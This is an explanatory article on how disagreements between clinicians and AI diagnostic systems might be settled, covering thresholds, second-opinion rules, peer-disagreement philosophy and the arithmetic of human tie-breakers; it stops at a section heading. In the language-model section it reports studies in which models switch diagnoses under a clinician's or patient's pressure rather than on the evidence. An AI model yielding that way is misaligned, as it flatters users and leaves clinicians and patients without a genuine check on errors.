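# Settling disagreements between clinicians and AI: human tie-breakers and decision hierarchies in medicine

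## What counts as a disagreement between a clinician and an AI system?

Many hospitals use decision support systems, which are software that analyses a scan or a patient's record and gives the clinician a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a recommendation. This output sometimes differs from the clinician's own conclusion. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) begins with a simple case in which the treating physician reads a patient's CT scan as normal but the AI system flags an abnormality. Ordinarily, the physician in charge, who answers for the patient's care and settles the final diagnosis or treatment, decides whether to investigate further.

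One proposal is to appoint a tie-breaker, a human clinician who decides when a clinician and an AI system (or two clinicians) disagree. A related proposal is to agree in advance on a decision hierarchy, an order of authority that sets out who decides, who may object and who receives objections. How well either would work depends a good deal on what the two sides differ about, and "disagreement" covers several different situations. Pozzi and colleagues use the word for any case in which the system's output diverges from the clinician's preferred course of action, and add that this does not make the software an agent with opinions of its own.

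### What the systems put out

An AI system's simplest output is a label. *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled* (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024) evaluated an AI mammography program in Birmingham that marked regions of interest and labeled each case "recall" (ask the screened person to return for further tests) or "no recall". If the program's label is "recall" and the radiologist would not recall the woman, the two clearly disagree.

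An AI system's label usually comes from applying a cut-off to a score. The mammography system in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* scores each suspicious finding from 1 to 100 and marks it on the image only if the score exceeds a threshold set by the user (60 by default). With the default threshold, a finding that scores 58 is not marked, and a radiologist who saw nothing there will assume the system agrees.

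Other systems recommend a treatment. Systems built on large language models can also give an argument for a diagnosis, including the findings for and against it. A clinician can check the argument against the patient's record and ask follow-up questions, which a score alone does not allow. The argument may still be wrong, and it may not match the computation that produced the answer.

Lowering the threshold makes the system flag more people. It catches a larger share of those who have the disease (its sensitivity rises) but correctly clears a smaller share of those who do not (its specificity falls). In a screening programme, a lower threshold also produces more disagreements with clinicians, because nearly everyone is healthy and clinicians read most images as normal.

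*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of threshold can affect the number of disagreements. It reports a test of a commercial system that scored 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme from 0 to 100. The system flagged 18.6% of the mammograms with a single threshold of 23, and 12.7% with a separate threshold for each of the three types of mammography machine (16, 30 and 37). In the original screening, at least one of the two radiologists had noticed an abnormality in 6.3%. Subtracting 6.3% from each figure gives the minimum share of mammograms that the system flagged but in which neither radiologist had seen anything wrong: 12.3% (about 2,800) with the single threshold and 6.4% (about 1,450) with the separate ones. With the separate thresholds, the system flagged 101 of the 115 cancers that screening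 had detected, compared with 99 with the single threshold.

The scores also depended on the machine. The median was 10 on the Siemens machine and 3 on the Philips machine, so a score of 20 fell within the middle half of Siemens results but far above the middle half of Philips results. A radiologist who did not know this could easily misjudge how strongly the system's output conflicted with a normal reading.

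Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, when they ran Google's mammography system silently alongside human readers at two London screening services. They had set the threshold using images from 2016. In 2023 the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After about two weeks the team reset the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, compared with 4.7% for the human readers at both services. The mix of women varied from week to week, so the reset may not explain the whole drop.

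Some developers tune the threshold to the hospital from the start. In the British study *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer used 10,000 earlier cases from each screening centre to fit the threshold to the local recall rate. How often a system contradicts the local clinicians therefore depends partly on the choice of threshold, which involves a value judgement. In *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*, Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022) object to built-in thresholds because patients differ in how they regard the risks of a false alarm and a missed disease.

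Clinicians consult a colleague when they are in doubt, but *When the Algorithm Speaks First* points out that an AI system delivers its output on every case before anyone asks. The system can therefore contradict a clinician who had no doubts.

### Mistakes, malfunctions and disagreements

The ethicists Hendrik Kempt, Jan-Christoph Heilinger and Saskia Nagel call any mismatch between an AI system's diagnostic output and the physician's expectation a conflict, and they sort conflicts by cause. The cause is a mistake if the physician operated the system wrongly or misapplied the evidence, and a malfunction if a fault in the system produced a false result. They use "disagreement" mainly for conflicts in which neither side has made an identifiable error and the evidence allows both conclusions.

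They illustrate this with a physician who uses a decision support system to help detect breast cancer in three patients.

- With the first patient, the physician copies down wrong information about her earlier cancer treatment and plans as if she had never had any. The system's output correctly takes the earlier treatment into account. This is a mistake, and the remedy is to correct the notes.
- The system's output for the second patient is very late-stage cancer with little chance of recovery. She reports no complaints, and it soon emerges that the system misread her images. This is a malfunction, and the physician can disregard the output.
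- For the third patient, the physician finds no cancer and the system's output is an early-stage tumour. The physician can see how the images might support that result and is not certain enough to reject it. Only this case is a disagreement in the strict sense.

Neither of the first two patients needs a tie-breaker, because once someone has found the error, the side without it prevails. The third patient is harder because checking has found no error on either side. One conclusion must still be wrong, since she either has a tumour or does not, but nobody can tell which one from how each side reached its conclusion.

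Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel call a disagreement "meaningful" when the physician can understand how the system reached its diagnosis well enough to see it as a reasonable reading of the evidence. The physician may still reject the diagnosis but must give reasons, as with a colleague's second opinion (another clinician's assessment of the same case, made as carefully as a first assessment).

The scheme would be harder to apply in a clinic than on paper, because at the moment of conflict the physician does not know which of the three situations this is, and finds out, if at all, by rechecking the notes and images. Marked regions or a written argument give the physician something to check, but with only a score of 71, a malfunction may look exactly like a disagreement.

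### What the two sides can differ about

A clinician and an AI system may disagree even when neither has made an error. They may differ about the evidence, what it shows, how to weigh the risks, or what matters to the patient. Pozzi and colleagues use an invented case that contains most of these differences. A 75-year-old with chronic kidney disease and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding arrives at an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a clot in one of the minor arteries of the lung. Untreated embolisms can be fatal, but clots this small may not always need treatment, and anticoagulants, the drugs that prevent clotting, can cause serious bleeding. Clinical guidelines give no definite answer. The AI system recommends a full dose of anticoagulants, while the experienced Dr. Parker prefers to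 give no drugs and monitor the patient closely.

Dr. Parker and the system may differ partly because they have different information. The system works mainly from the scan, while Dr. Parker can see how ill the patient looks and hear what the patient reports. Another clinician can help with this only by examining the patient or supplying the missing information. A colleague who sees only the scan lacks the same information the system does.

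In the opening case, the physician reads a scan as normal and the system flags it, so the disagreement is about what the evidence shows. Another clinician can help most with this kind of disagreement, because the question has a correct answer, a specialist may be better able to find it, and later tests may confirm which reading was right.

Disagreements about how to weigh risks are different. In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma describe a 68-year-old whose symptoms could come from the heart or the gut. The physician suspects the gut and suggests outpatient follow-up, while the AI system flags a high probability of a cardiac event and recommends immediate admission. Suppose everyone accepted a 15% chance of a cardiac event. Someone who counts a missed event as nine times as bad as a needless admission should admit the patient whenever the chance is above 10%,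 while someone who counts it as three times as bad should admit only above 25%. At 15%, the first would admit the patient and the second would not, even though they agree on the facts. A second clinician could correct the 15% if it were wrong, but could only add another opinion on how bad one error is compared with the other.

Dr. Parker's case also has this feature. Both courses are cautious, since one guards against the clot and the other against a bleed. The patient has had bad experiences with anticoagulants and is worried about taking them again. How much that worry should count depends on the patient's own values, so another physician cannot settle it, though a physician can explain the options and ask the patient.

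### Four ways to respond

Under some arrangements, the physician would never have to choose between two conflicting answers. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes one that averages the clinician's and the algorithm's probabilities for each possible diagnosis. If the clinician's probability for a heart problem were 20% and the algorithm's were 70%, the combined probability would be 45%. The literature describes four responses for cases where the two answers remain separate.

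Deference means following the system's output against one's own judgement. Bjerring and Busch give the clearest argument for it in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*. They argue that practitioners who know of a more knowledgeable, accurate and reliable source should treat it as an expert and, other things being equal, adopt its conclusions. Their argument concerns future systems assumed to outperform human practitioners in all these respects. They also worry that patients cannot properly share in a decision whose grounds their doctor does not understand. Pozzi and colleagues count Grote and Berens (2020) as defenders of deference too, because *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare* calls deferring a reasonable choice when an algorithm has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. That label is too strong, because the paper mainly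 argues that such algorithms bring trade-offs, both in what clinicians can know and in what they ought to do.

Overruling an AI system means setting its output aside. The World Health Organization, the American Medical Association and the Montréal Declaration on responsible AI all want a human to be able to override the system or to make the final decision, and European law has similar provisions. Future doctors seem to agree. In the survey *German medical students' views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail over that of a well-tested and accurate algorithm, and 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's should. On a separate question, 30.5% agreed that the patient should choose. Overruling takes some work. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) gives the example of a thyroid nodule that an endocrinologist judges to be a harmless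 cyst but an AI tool flags as highly suspicious. To override the tool, the doctor has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy.

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose a "rule of disagreement" that requires a second opinion from another physician when an AI diagnosis contradicts that of the physician in charge. If the two diagnoses match, the rule requires no further step. Kempt and Nagel regard the two physicians as epistemic peers, people about equally well informed and competent on the question, who can exchange reasons and change their minds.

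Pozzi and colleagues favour keeping the disagreement open. They accept that deferring, overruling or asking a colleague may each be right on occasion, but they reject any standard protocol for all cases. A physician can suspend judgement, look for more evidence, repeat a test, adjust a dose or send the patient to a different specialist. Dr. Parker might settle on a short course of anticoagulants, which neither she nor the system had proposed at first. But the patient still has to be either treated or left untreated in the meantime. While Dr. Parker holds off treatment to gather more evidence, the patient goes without anticoagulants, as Dr. Parker preferred from the start.

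## Why ask another physician to settle it?

Of the four responses, only a second opinion brings in someone who has not yet taken a side. Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement would require another physician to give a second opinion when the diagnosis of "an autonomous AI diagnostic system contradicts the initial diagnosis of the physician-in-charge".

The rule applies only to "autonomous" systems. Kempt and Nagel use a five-level scale from the cardiologist Eric Topol, which runs from software that only supplies extra information to software that diagnoses and treats without a human. They have in mind systems around the middle of the scale, which produce a complete diagnosis but leave a physician to supervise it or decide on treatment. The rule probably wouldn't apply to a program that only marks a spot on a scan for a radiologist to check.

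They are less exact about what counts as a contradiction. In one place they say the system's diagnosis must deviate "too far" from the physician's, but they don't specify how far. If one diagnosis is an early-stage tumour and the other a late-stage tumour, that might or might not count as a contradiction.

In the article, the physician in charge still makes the final diagnosis after hearing from the second physician. If the second physician agrees with the AI system and the physician in charge remains unconvinced, the rule provides no further step, and the physician in charge may proceed against both opinions. However, Kempt and Nagel's short summary for a wider audience, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, describes a human third opinion "to break the tie". David Luxton, whose earlier work Kempt and Nagel cite for the idea of AI second opinions, also takes the article's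 rule to keep the physician in charge. Luxton's commentary, *AI decision-support*, interprets the rule as implying that a person must ultimately make the decision.

### The argument for the rule

Kempt and Nagel start from what physicians owe each other. A patient or physician may ask for a second opinion, or a programme may require one, as German breast screening does. They argue that the second physician always owes the patient as much care as the first, and that a physician who asks a colleague must share all the evidence, without withholding any to get the answer she wants. Two licensed physicians who have studied the same evidence with the same care are epistemic peers. If they disagree, the physician in charge should become less confident and may not dismiss the other diagnosis without justifying that decision.

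Physicians can settle such a disagreement by exchanging reasons. One might point to a shadow on the scan, and the other might explain it as an old scar. Then one persuades the other, or they agree that they need another test. Kempt and Nagel argue that this ability to weigh evidence and defend a conclusion is what makes someone an expert.

Kempt and Nagel argue that an AI system cannot take part in the exchange. The physician can give all her reasons, but the output depends only on the data. She could change the system's settings, but she might keep changing them until the output looked sensible to her, and it would no longer be a check on her judgement. They also doubt that explanation software solves the problem. One such method, LIME, estimates which features of a case most affected a particular output. If it highlights the edge of a shadow on an X-ray, the physician still has to work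 out why an edge like that might mean cancer, and her own assumptions shape the answer. In their view, she gets more evidence to interpret but not a second expert's reasons.

The physician is not permitted to ignore the AI's output, since its purpose is to check her, but she cannot argue with it either. She cannot explain to the patient why it is right if she adopts it, or say where it went wrong if she rejects it. Two physicians who disagree share the burden of justification roughly evenly, but here it falls entirely on her.

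Kempt and Nagel argue that the physician can't resolve the disagreement by following whichever side has the better record. A good record gives grounds for expecting a system to be right in general, but it doesn't explain the system's diagnosis of this patient, so following the record picks a side without resolving the disagreement. If the diagnosis then proves wrong, they add, nobody has made it in a way that would make them responsible for it. They also present the case for relying on the record. Regulators can require a high standard of accuracy before they certify a system, and doctors already prescribe drugs without fully understanding how they work, while society deals with the resulting injuries through rules on compensation.

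A second physician can supply what is missing by giving reasons and sharing responsibility. In their summary, Kempt and Nagel give the example of a colleague whose mistaken second opinion leads the physician in charge to abandon a correct diagnosis. The physician in charge is then no longer solely to blame for the error, at least morally, whatever the legal liability.

Kempt and Nagel support this with an analogy. A physician asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague reaches a different diagnosis but dies in an accident before the two can discuss it. They hold that we would not allow the surviving physician to adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it. The same applies to an AI system, which can never bear responsibility for its diagnosis.

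The analogy is more convincing about responsibility than about evidence. The colleague's death does not make the diagnosis less likely to be right. A sensible physician would recheck the scan for whatever the colleague might have seen. If she found it, she could adopt the diagnosis and answer for it herself. If she found nothing, she would probably call someone else, as the rule requires. The analogy therefore supports calling another physician when a recheck doesn't explain the contrary diagnosis, which is a weaker requirement than calling one whenever the diagnoses differ.

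Kempt and Nagel allow one exception. If developers produce diagnostic tools that laypeople can use where there are no doctors, the duty to provide care outweighs the concern about responsibility. They do not discuss a clinic with a single doctor and no colleague to call, but the same reasoning would presumably let that doctor decide alone. The exception also implies that a diagnosis nobody can be held responsible for may be better than no diagnosis.

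### What the equal weight view contributes

The idea that a physician should become less confident when a peer disagrees comes from a debate in philosophy. Kempt and Nagel rely on the equal weight view, which holds that people should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as their own. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) defends this view with the example of a horse race. Two friends who regard each other as equally good judges watch the same finish. One is confident that Horse A won, and the other is equally confident that Horse B won. Elga argues that each should now consider their own judgement only 50% likely to be correct.

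Suppose one friend gave herself a 70% chance of being right instead. After 100 such disagreements, she would credit herself with about 70 correct calls and her friend with about 30, and would conclude that she was the better judge without having seen a photograph of any finish. Elga calls this absurd, because she has learned only that they disagree. A radiologist who favoured her own reading in every dispute with a colleague could likewise come to think herself the better reader without checking any biopsy results.

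One rival is the right-reasons view, which Elga finds in earlier work by the philosopher Thomas Kelly. On this view, the proper response depends on who has read the evidence correctly. If a scan does show a tumour and one physician has recognised it, she may keep her diagnosis and her colleague should revise theirs. Kelly modifies this position in a later paper, *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, but still calls the equal weight view false. Kempt and Nagel cite that paper when they introduce the equal weight view, but do not mention that Kelly rejects it. The right-reasons view is hard to apply during a dispute, because both physicians believe they have read the scan correctly. It still gives them a motive to compare reasons, since doing so might show them who is right.

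Neither view excludes AI systems. Elga counts someone as a peer on a question if one thinks, before working through it, that the two would be equally likely to be mistaken if they disagreed. A peer in this sense doesn't have to give reasons. Kelly applies the same idea to two thermometers that have been equally reliable. If one reads 68 degrees and the other reads 72, neither owner should trust their own more. By this standard, a diagnostic system that is wrong as often as the physician is her peer, and one that is wrong less often is her superior. In either case, she should give its output at least as much weight as her own diagnosis, which comes close to deference.

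Kempt and Nagel avoid that result only by adding that peers in medicine must be able to exchange reasons. Their rule therefore depends on this requirement and on the point about responsibility, and it depends less on the equal weight view than they suggest.

Elga also leaves more room for common sense than the rule of disagreement does. Two friends divide a modest restaurant bill, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. The first may trust her own figure, because when an answer strikes her as absurd, the other person has usually made a mistake. A physician could reasonably treat an absurd AI output the same way, as a probable malfunction, but the rule, read literally, would send it to a colleague.

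### Does agreement need justifying too?

Under the rule, no second physician is needed when the first physician and the system agree. Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, a commentary on the article, reply that agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does. Two physicians may reach the same diagnosis for different reasons or by coincidence, so they have to compare their reasons to find out whether one judgement supports the other. An opaque system provides no reasons to compare, whether or not its output matches the physician's. Jongsma and Sand argue that if an unexplained disagreement requires another physician, so does an unexplained agreement. Every patient would then need two physicians as well as the AI system, and diagnosis would take longer than it did without the system. They regard this as a possible reason to reject the rule altogether.

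In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, and their first diagnosis differed from the AI recommendation in 499. Under the rule, 38% of the assessments would have gone to another physician, compared with all of them under Jongsma and Sand's reasoning. Even 38% would be a heavy load for most departments. An ordinary clinic might well see fewer conflicts, since residents accounted for 423 of the 499.

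Whether the rule saves work also depends on what a hospital did before. If two physicians already assess every case, the AI system can replace one, and a second physician is needed only when the diagnoses conflict. Every referral to a colleague adds work if physicians normally assess cases alone. Kempt and Nagel concede that much of the promised speed is lost if the physician must always make a diagnosis first.

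The best reply to Jongsma and Sand is that a match and a conflict leave the physician with different problems. When the system's diagnosis matches hers, she cannot explain how the system reached it, but she can give the patient her own reasons and does not have to rely on the system. When the two diagnoses conflict, she has no reasons to give for the system's. Her diagnosis is also more likely to be right when it matches that of a reasonably accurate system than when it conflicts. A hospital with few physicians available to give second opinions will therefore usually do more good by having them review conflicts. Jongsma and Sand list less demanding ways to handle matches, such as using more interpretable systems and training physicians to notice when a system's accuracy declines.

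This reply assumes that physicians do not rely on an AI's agreement with them, but there is evidence that they do. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* describes clinicians deciding whether to give a patient fluids or drugs to raise blood pressure. Some became more confident when the AI information fitted a plan they had already made. One took "a little reassurance" from seeing that most clinicians had made the same choice. Cardiologists interviewed for *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* likewise said they would rely on a system when it confirmed their own view.

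When the clinician and the system agree on a wrong diagnosis, the clinician becomes more confident in it, and no one else reviews the case because the rule brings in a second physician only when they disagree. Pozzi and colleagues call this false confirmation, a term from Rosenbacke and colleagues (2025), and object that the second opinion approach treats the AI system purely as a "confirmation machine". How much harm this does depends on how often the clinician and the system are wrong about the same patients.

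A match between the physician and the AI is stronger evidence if the system has examined the patient's data itself. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) concerns groups of AI agents that discuss a case, but its advice applies here too. A later assessment provides assurance only if it returns to the source material and contributes something, such as new evidence, a gap in the information or a challenge to an unsupported claim. A system that reads the raw scan without knowing the physician's diagnosis has at least returned to the source. A chatbot that sees only the physician's notes may just repeat her interpretation.

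The order matters for the physician as well. Kempt and Nagel worry that physicians will look at the AI diagnosis first and then work backwards to one of their own that fits it. The two diagnoses would then match without any independent check. They suggest systems that give a diagnosis only after the physician has committed to her own, together with an appeal to professional ethics.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) shows why this could matter. It follows a system for detecting pulmonary embolism over the five years after its introduction in 2019. Radiologists disagreed with the system in a steady 2–3% of the cases where it found no embolism, but their disagreement fell substantially over the years in cases where it found one. The fall has several possible explanations. It would be welcome if the radiologists or the system had improved, but if the radiologists had learned to go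 along with the system, a hospital using the rule would have asked for fewer second opinions just as it needed them more.

### Do physicians really exchange reasons?

Kempt and Nagel's contrast between a colleague and a machine assumes that physicians talk their disagreements through. A commentary in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, which also published their article, questions whether physicians who request a second opinion exchange reasons. Some of what Kempt and Nagel say about second opinions supports this doubt. When a patient distrusts a diagnosis and goes to another doctor, the two doctors may never communicate. Physicians often ask colleagues for a view informally, and Kempt and Nagel admit that such requests are hard to distinguish from everyday consultation. A physician who takes a colleague's brief answer on trust is using the colleague much as she would use a diagnostic system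 with a good record.

Kempt and Nagel can answer that they are describing how physicians ought to settle disagreements, since they say the final diagnosis "ideally" draws on both opinions and on a justification for preferring one of them. A colleague who gave a one-word answer can also explain it later if the physician asks. This is a fair defence of the principle, but it makes the rule more demanding than it looks. A hospital that collected a second signature without discussion would follow the rule as worded but gain little of its benefit.

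Pozzi and colleagues point out that the two physicians can exchange reasons with each other, but this does not resolve the disagreement with the AI system. If the second physician independently reaches the system's diagnosis, she can give the reasons that the system could not. If she agrees with the first physician, the system's output remains unexplained, and the system may have detected something that neither physician can see.

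The ear study shows that this risk is real when the system is good. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports that clinicians rejected the AI recommendation in 104 of the 499 conflicts, and their final diagnosis was correct in only 33 of those. The professors of otology, the most senior readers, did better but were still right in only 11 of 26. When clinicians accepted the recommendation, they were right in 379 of 395 cases. Clinicians who rejected a weaker system's recommendations would have been right more often. But two physicians who reject a strong system's output together may feel more secure than one would, without being more accurate.

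### The patient with a small clot

Pozzi and colleagues test the second opinion approach on Dr. Parker's patient. The AI system recommends a full dose of anticoagulants, but Dr. Parker prefers close monitoring. They suppose that the system performs about as well as human clinicians and that the hospital has used it for more than five years, so Dr. Parker cannot dismiss it as untested.

Pozzi and colleagues first object that a second opinion takes time. Up to 30% of patients with an untreated acute pulmonary embolism die, and treatment works only if given promptly, so a delay could harm the patient. Strictly, Kempt and Nagel's rule does not apply here, because Dr. Parker and the system agree on the diagnosis and differ only about treatment. Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge this and extend the rule to treatment. The extension is natural, but it means their case mainly tests the extended rule,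 not the original.

The extended rule can also withstand the objection in many cases. Dr. Parker's patient is stable and the clot is small, and a colleague in an emergency department may be a few steps away. The alternatives Pozzi and colleagues recommend, such as gathering more evidence or repeating a test, take time too. Cardiologists surveyed for *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* said they would most often order further investigations if an AI system contradicted them about coronary artery disease. Many also mentioned a second opinion or advice from a colleague, which may well be quicker than another scan. Waiting would be indefensible if the patient were collapsing. But Kempt and Nagel already concede, in their exception for places without doctors, that the need for care can outweigh the concern about responsibility. By the same reasoning, a physician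 could treat first and consult afterwards.

Another objection is that the second physician may add a third view. Pozzi and colleagues imagine one who recommends dissolving the clot with thrombolytic drugs, a treatment doctors normally reserve for exceptional cases. Dr. Parker would then have three recommendations and no obvious way to choose.

Experts often differ in this way. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit in which three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to transcripts of the same 124 consultations. They reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist judged it. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, a legal article, warns that review by a second physician uses resources and may introduce subjectivity,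 but also says that it adds expertise and an understanding of context.

How serious this is depends on the question. A scan either shows a clot or does not, so a colleague who gives a definite answer must side with Dr. Parker or with the system. Treatment allows many answers, so a colleague may agree with neither. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* draws a similar distinction for judging AI-written notes. Whether a note preserved an emergency instruction has a right answer, so a disagreement about it points to an error. Clinicians can reasonably differ over whether a note is complete enough, and that disagreement is worth recording. A third view can also be an improvement. Pozzi and colleagues offer a short course of anticoagulants as a good outcome for Dr. Parker's patient, which is a third view and would have been no worse if a colleague had suggested it.

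Pozzi and colleagues also object that the approach seems to assume that the second physician will escape the limits and biases of human decision-making. But she can help even if she doesn't, as long as some of her mistakes differ from the first physician's. If Dr. Parker has become wary of anticoagulants because a recent patient bled badly, a colleague without that experience may weigh the risks differently, although she may not if she learned the same habits in the same department.

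The objection is strongest when the AI system is demonstrably good, because further human opinions may move the decision away from the more accurate source. Kempt and Nagel accept some loss of accuracy. They hold that in a disagreement the limits on explanation can outweigh risk, because someone must be able to justify the diagnosis and answer for it. That position would be hard to defend to a patient whose cancer the system found and two physicians dismissed.

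### Language models that argue back

Kempt and Nagel published their article in December 2021, and their examples are mostly systems that classify images. Physicians can now raise objections with a language model in ordinary words, and the model can answer a counterargument or suggest a test to distinguish an embolism from pneumonia. The premise that an AI system neither gives reasons nor responds to them is no longer true without qualification.

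Kempt and Nagel say that physicians explain a diagnosis by referring to evidence and medical theory, not to their own mental pathways. By that standard, the premise cannot be defended by saying that a model's written argument is not how it really reached its answer. A physician can still assess the argument as she would assess a colleague's letter.

Where an argument came from still matters when the radiologist disputes it. Suppose a colleague diagnoses cancer because of white specks on a mammogram, and she shows that the specks are dust on the detector. The colleague should now be less sure of the diagnosis. But if a model's stated reasons played no part in producing its answer, refuting them reveals little about whether the answer is right, and the model may produce another argument for the same conclusion. *In AI we trust*, a physician's commentary, notes that a model's output may change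 with the wording of the question or with a new version of the model, neither of which has anything to do with the patient. Pozzi and colleagues add that explanations sometimes give users a false sense of justification.

A model may also change its answer too readily when a clinician objects. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tests this by recording a model's diagnosis, presenting a clinician's argument for a different one, and checking whether the model switches to the clinician's answer. As its title indicates, clinicians can steer a model toward both accurate and harmful recommendations. A model that changes its answer whenever a physician objects is of little use as a check on that physician.

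*The Patient Is Always Right* (2026) examines a similar weakness using simulated patients who dispute a model's diagnosis. One patient, who has already consulted other AI systems, first reports that another system reached a different conclusion, then presents that system's reasoning, and finally appeals to the agreement of several systems. The model is supposed to judge the evidence itself rather than defer to the other systems. The escalation helps show whether a model changes its answer in response to an argument or merely under pressure.

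Kempt and Nagel worried that a physician might adjust a system's settings until it gave her a sensible answer. With a compliant language model, she can get the same result by arguing with it, and may then believe she won the argument on its merits.

Language models can now discuss a case with a physician, but the concern about responsibility remains. *In AI we trust* argues that an AI system cannot take responsibility for its recommendations, and that companies will not want to accept that responsibility while a physician makes the final decision.

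Not every dispute needs a second physician. If the model identifies a finding that the physician in charge overlooked and can confirm, she can change her diagnosis and take responsibility for it. If the model's argument rests on something false, and she can find no other support for its answer, she can reject that answer and explain why. She needs a colleague when the argument seems plausible but lies outside her expertise, or when she has checked everything she can and still cannot tell which diagnosis is right. The colleague can then examine the patient and the scan afresh, which is likely to help more than further debate with the same model.

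## When does a tie-breaker make the decision more accurate?

A colleague who examines the case afresh can also be wrong. Whether referral makes diagnoses more accurate overall depends on how often the clinician, the AI system and the colleague are each right, and on how often they are wrong about the same patients. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a clot, a short calculation shows whether referral improves accuracy. The calculation treats the colleague's answer as final, unlike Kempt and Nagel's article.

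### The arithmetic of a referral

Let the clinician be right with probability a, the AI system with probability b and the tie-breaker with probability c. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so that an error by one of them about a patient makes an error by the others neither more nor less likely. The final decision can then be right in two ways:

- The clinician and the AI system are both right, with probability ab. They agree, so nobody refers the case.
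- Only one of them is right, with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a), or a + b − 2ab. The tie-breaker then has to pick the right side, and does so with probability c.

Adding the two gives the accuracy of the whole arrangement:

ab + c(a + b − 2ab)

Suppose the clinician and the tie-breaker are each correct for 85% of patients and the AI system is correct for 90%. The clinician and the system are both correct in 76.5% of cases and disagree in 22%. The tie-breaker settles 85% of those disagreements correctly, which adds 18.7 percentage points and brings overall accuracy to 95.2%, higher than any of the three alone.

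The other 4.8% of decisions are wrong. In 3.3% of all cases, the tie-breaker picks the wrong side. In the remaining 1.5%, the clinician and the AI system are both wrong, and they agree because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. These false confirmations never reach the tie-breaker, so even a perfect tie-breaker could raise accuracy only to 98.5%.

The formula also gives the accuracy of a majority vote among the three. Once two voters agree, the third vote cannot change the result, so a hospital can ask the tie-breaker only when the first two differ. For 1,000 patients, this takes 1,220 human readings, compared with 2,000 if both humans read every case.

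*Confirmation trees* (2023) proposed this procedure for humans and AI. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared it with a vote among three humans. If errors are independent and the humans are equally accurate, replacing the second human with an AI system makes the vote more accurate whenever the system is more accurate than the humans. The replacement reduces the number of human readings even when the system is only as accurate as they are. Three clinicians who are each right 85% of the time reach 93.9% accuracy by majority vote, and need about 2,255 readings per 1,000 patients if the third reads only when the first two disagree.

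Voting helps here because every voter is right more often than not. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, applies to independent voters who are equally accurate. If each is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% as the group grows, but it falls if each is right less than half the time. For example, if three independent readers each have a 40% chance of spotting a tumour, there is only a 35% chance that most of them will spot it.

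The formula gives the same accuracy whichever human reads first, but the order changes how many cases each one reads. Suppose a junior doctor is right 80% of the time, an expert 92% and an AI system 90%. Together they are right 95.9% of the time in either order. If the expert reads first, she reads all of a hospital's 1,000 cases, and the junior reads the 164 on which she and the AI disagree. If the junior reads first, the expert reads only 260. In a companion paper, Berger and colleagues recommend using scarce senior clinicians as tie-breakers.

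### When the AI system should decide alone

The tie-breaker changes the AI system's answer only when both humans reject it. In the example, they correctly overrule the system in 7.2% of cases and wrongly overrule it in 2.0%, so referral raises accuracy from the system's 90% to 95.2%.

As the system gets better, the humans correct fewer errors and introduce more. At 98% accuracy, they would correct its error in 1.4% of cases and overrule a right answer in 2.2%, so referral would lower accuracy from 98% to 97.2%. The system alone becomes better when

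b/(1 − b) > [a/(1 − a)] × [c/(1 − c)]

Each fraction is the odds of being right. A clinician who is right 85% of the time has odds of 5.7 to 1, and multiplying the odds for two such clinicians gives about 32 to 1. An AI system must be right about 97% of the time to match that.

This limit is a special case of a theorem on weighted voting. The theorem assumes that voters err independently, are equally accurate whichever answer is true, and have no prior reason to favor either answer. Under these assumptions, the most accurate rule gives each voter a weight equal to the logarithm of their odds of being right, then chooses the side with more total weight. Each clinician in the example has a weight of 1.73, and the AI system has a weight of 2.20. Any two of them outweigh the third, so an ordinary majority vote is the best rule. If the system were 97% accurate, its weight would be 3.48, slightly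 more than the clinicians' combined 3.47, and the best rule would be to follow the system even when both clinicians disagree with it.

The theorem applies equally to an outstanding human. If the tie-breaker's weight exceeds the combined weight of the clinician and the AI system, she should decide every case herself, provided she has time. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses* describes a 2016 study, led by Ralf Kurvers, that found a similar limit among doctors. The researchers combined more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors in groups, adopting either the majority's diagnosis or the most confident doctor's. The group could outperform its best member only when the doctors were similarly accurate. When their accuracy differed too much, relying on the best doctor gave better results.

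To apply the limit, a hospital needs to know how accurate its clinicians and its AI system are on the same patients. Few hospitals will know this precisely, and near the limit, small errors in the estimates can reverse the answer.

### Disputed cases are harder

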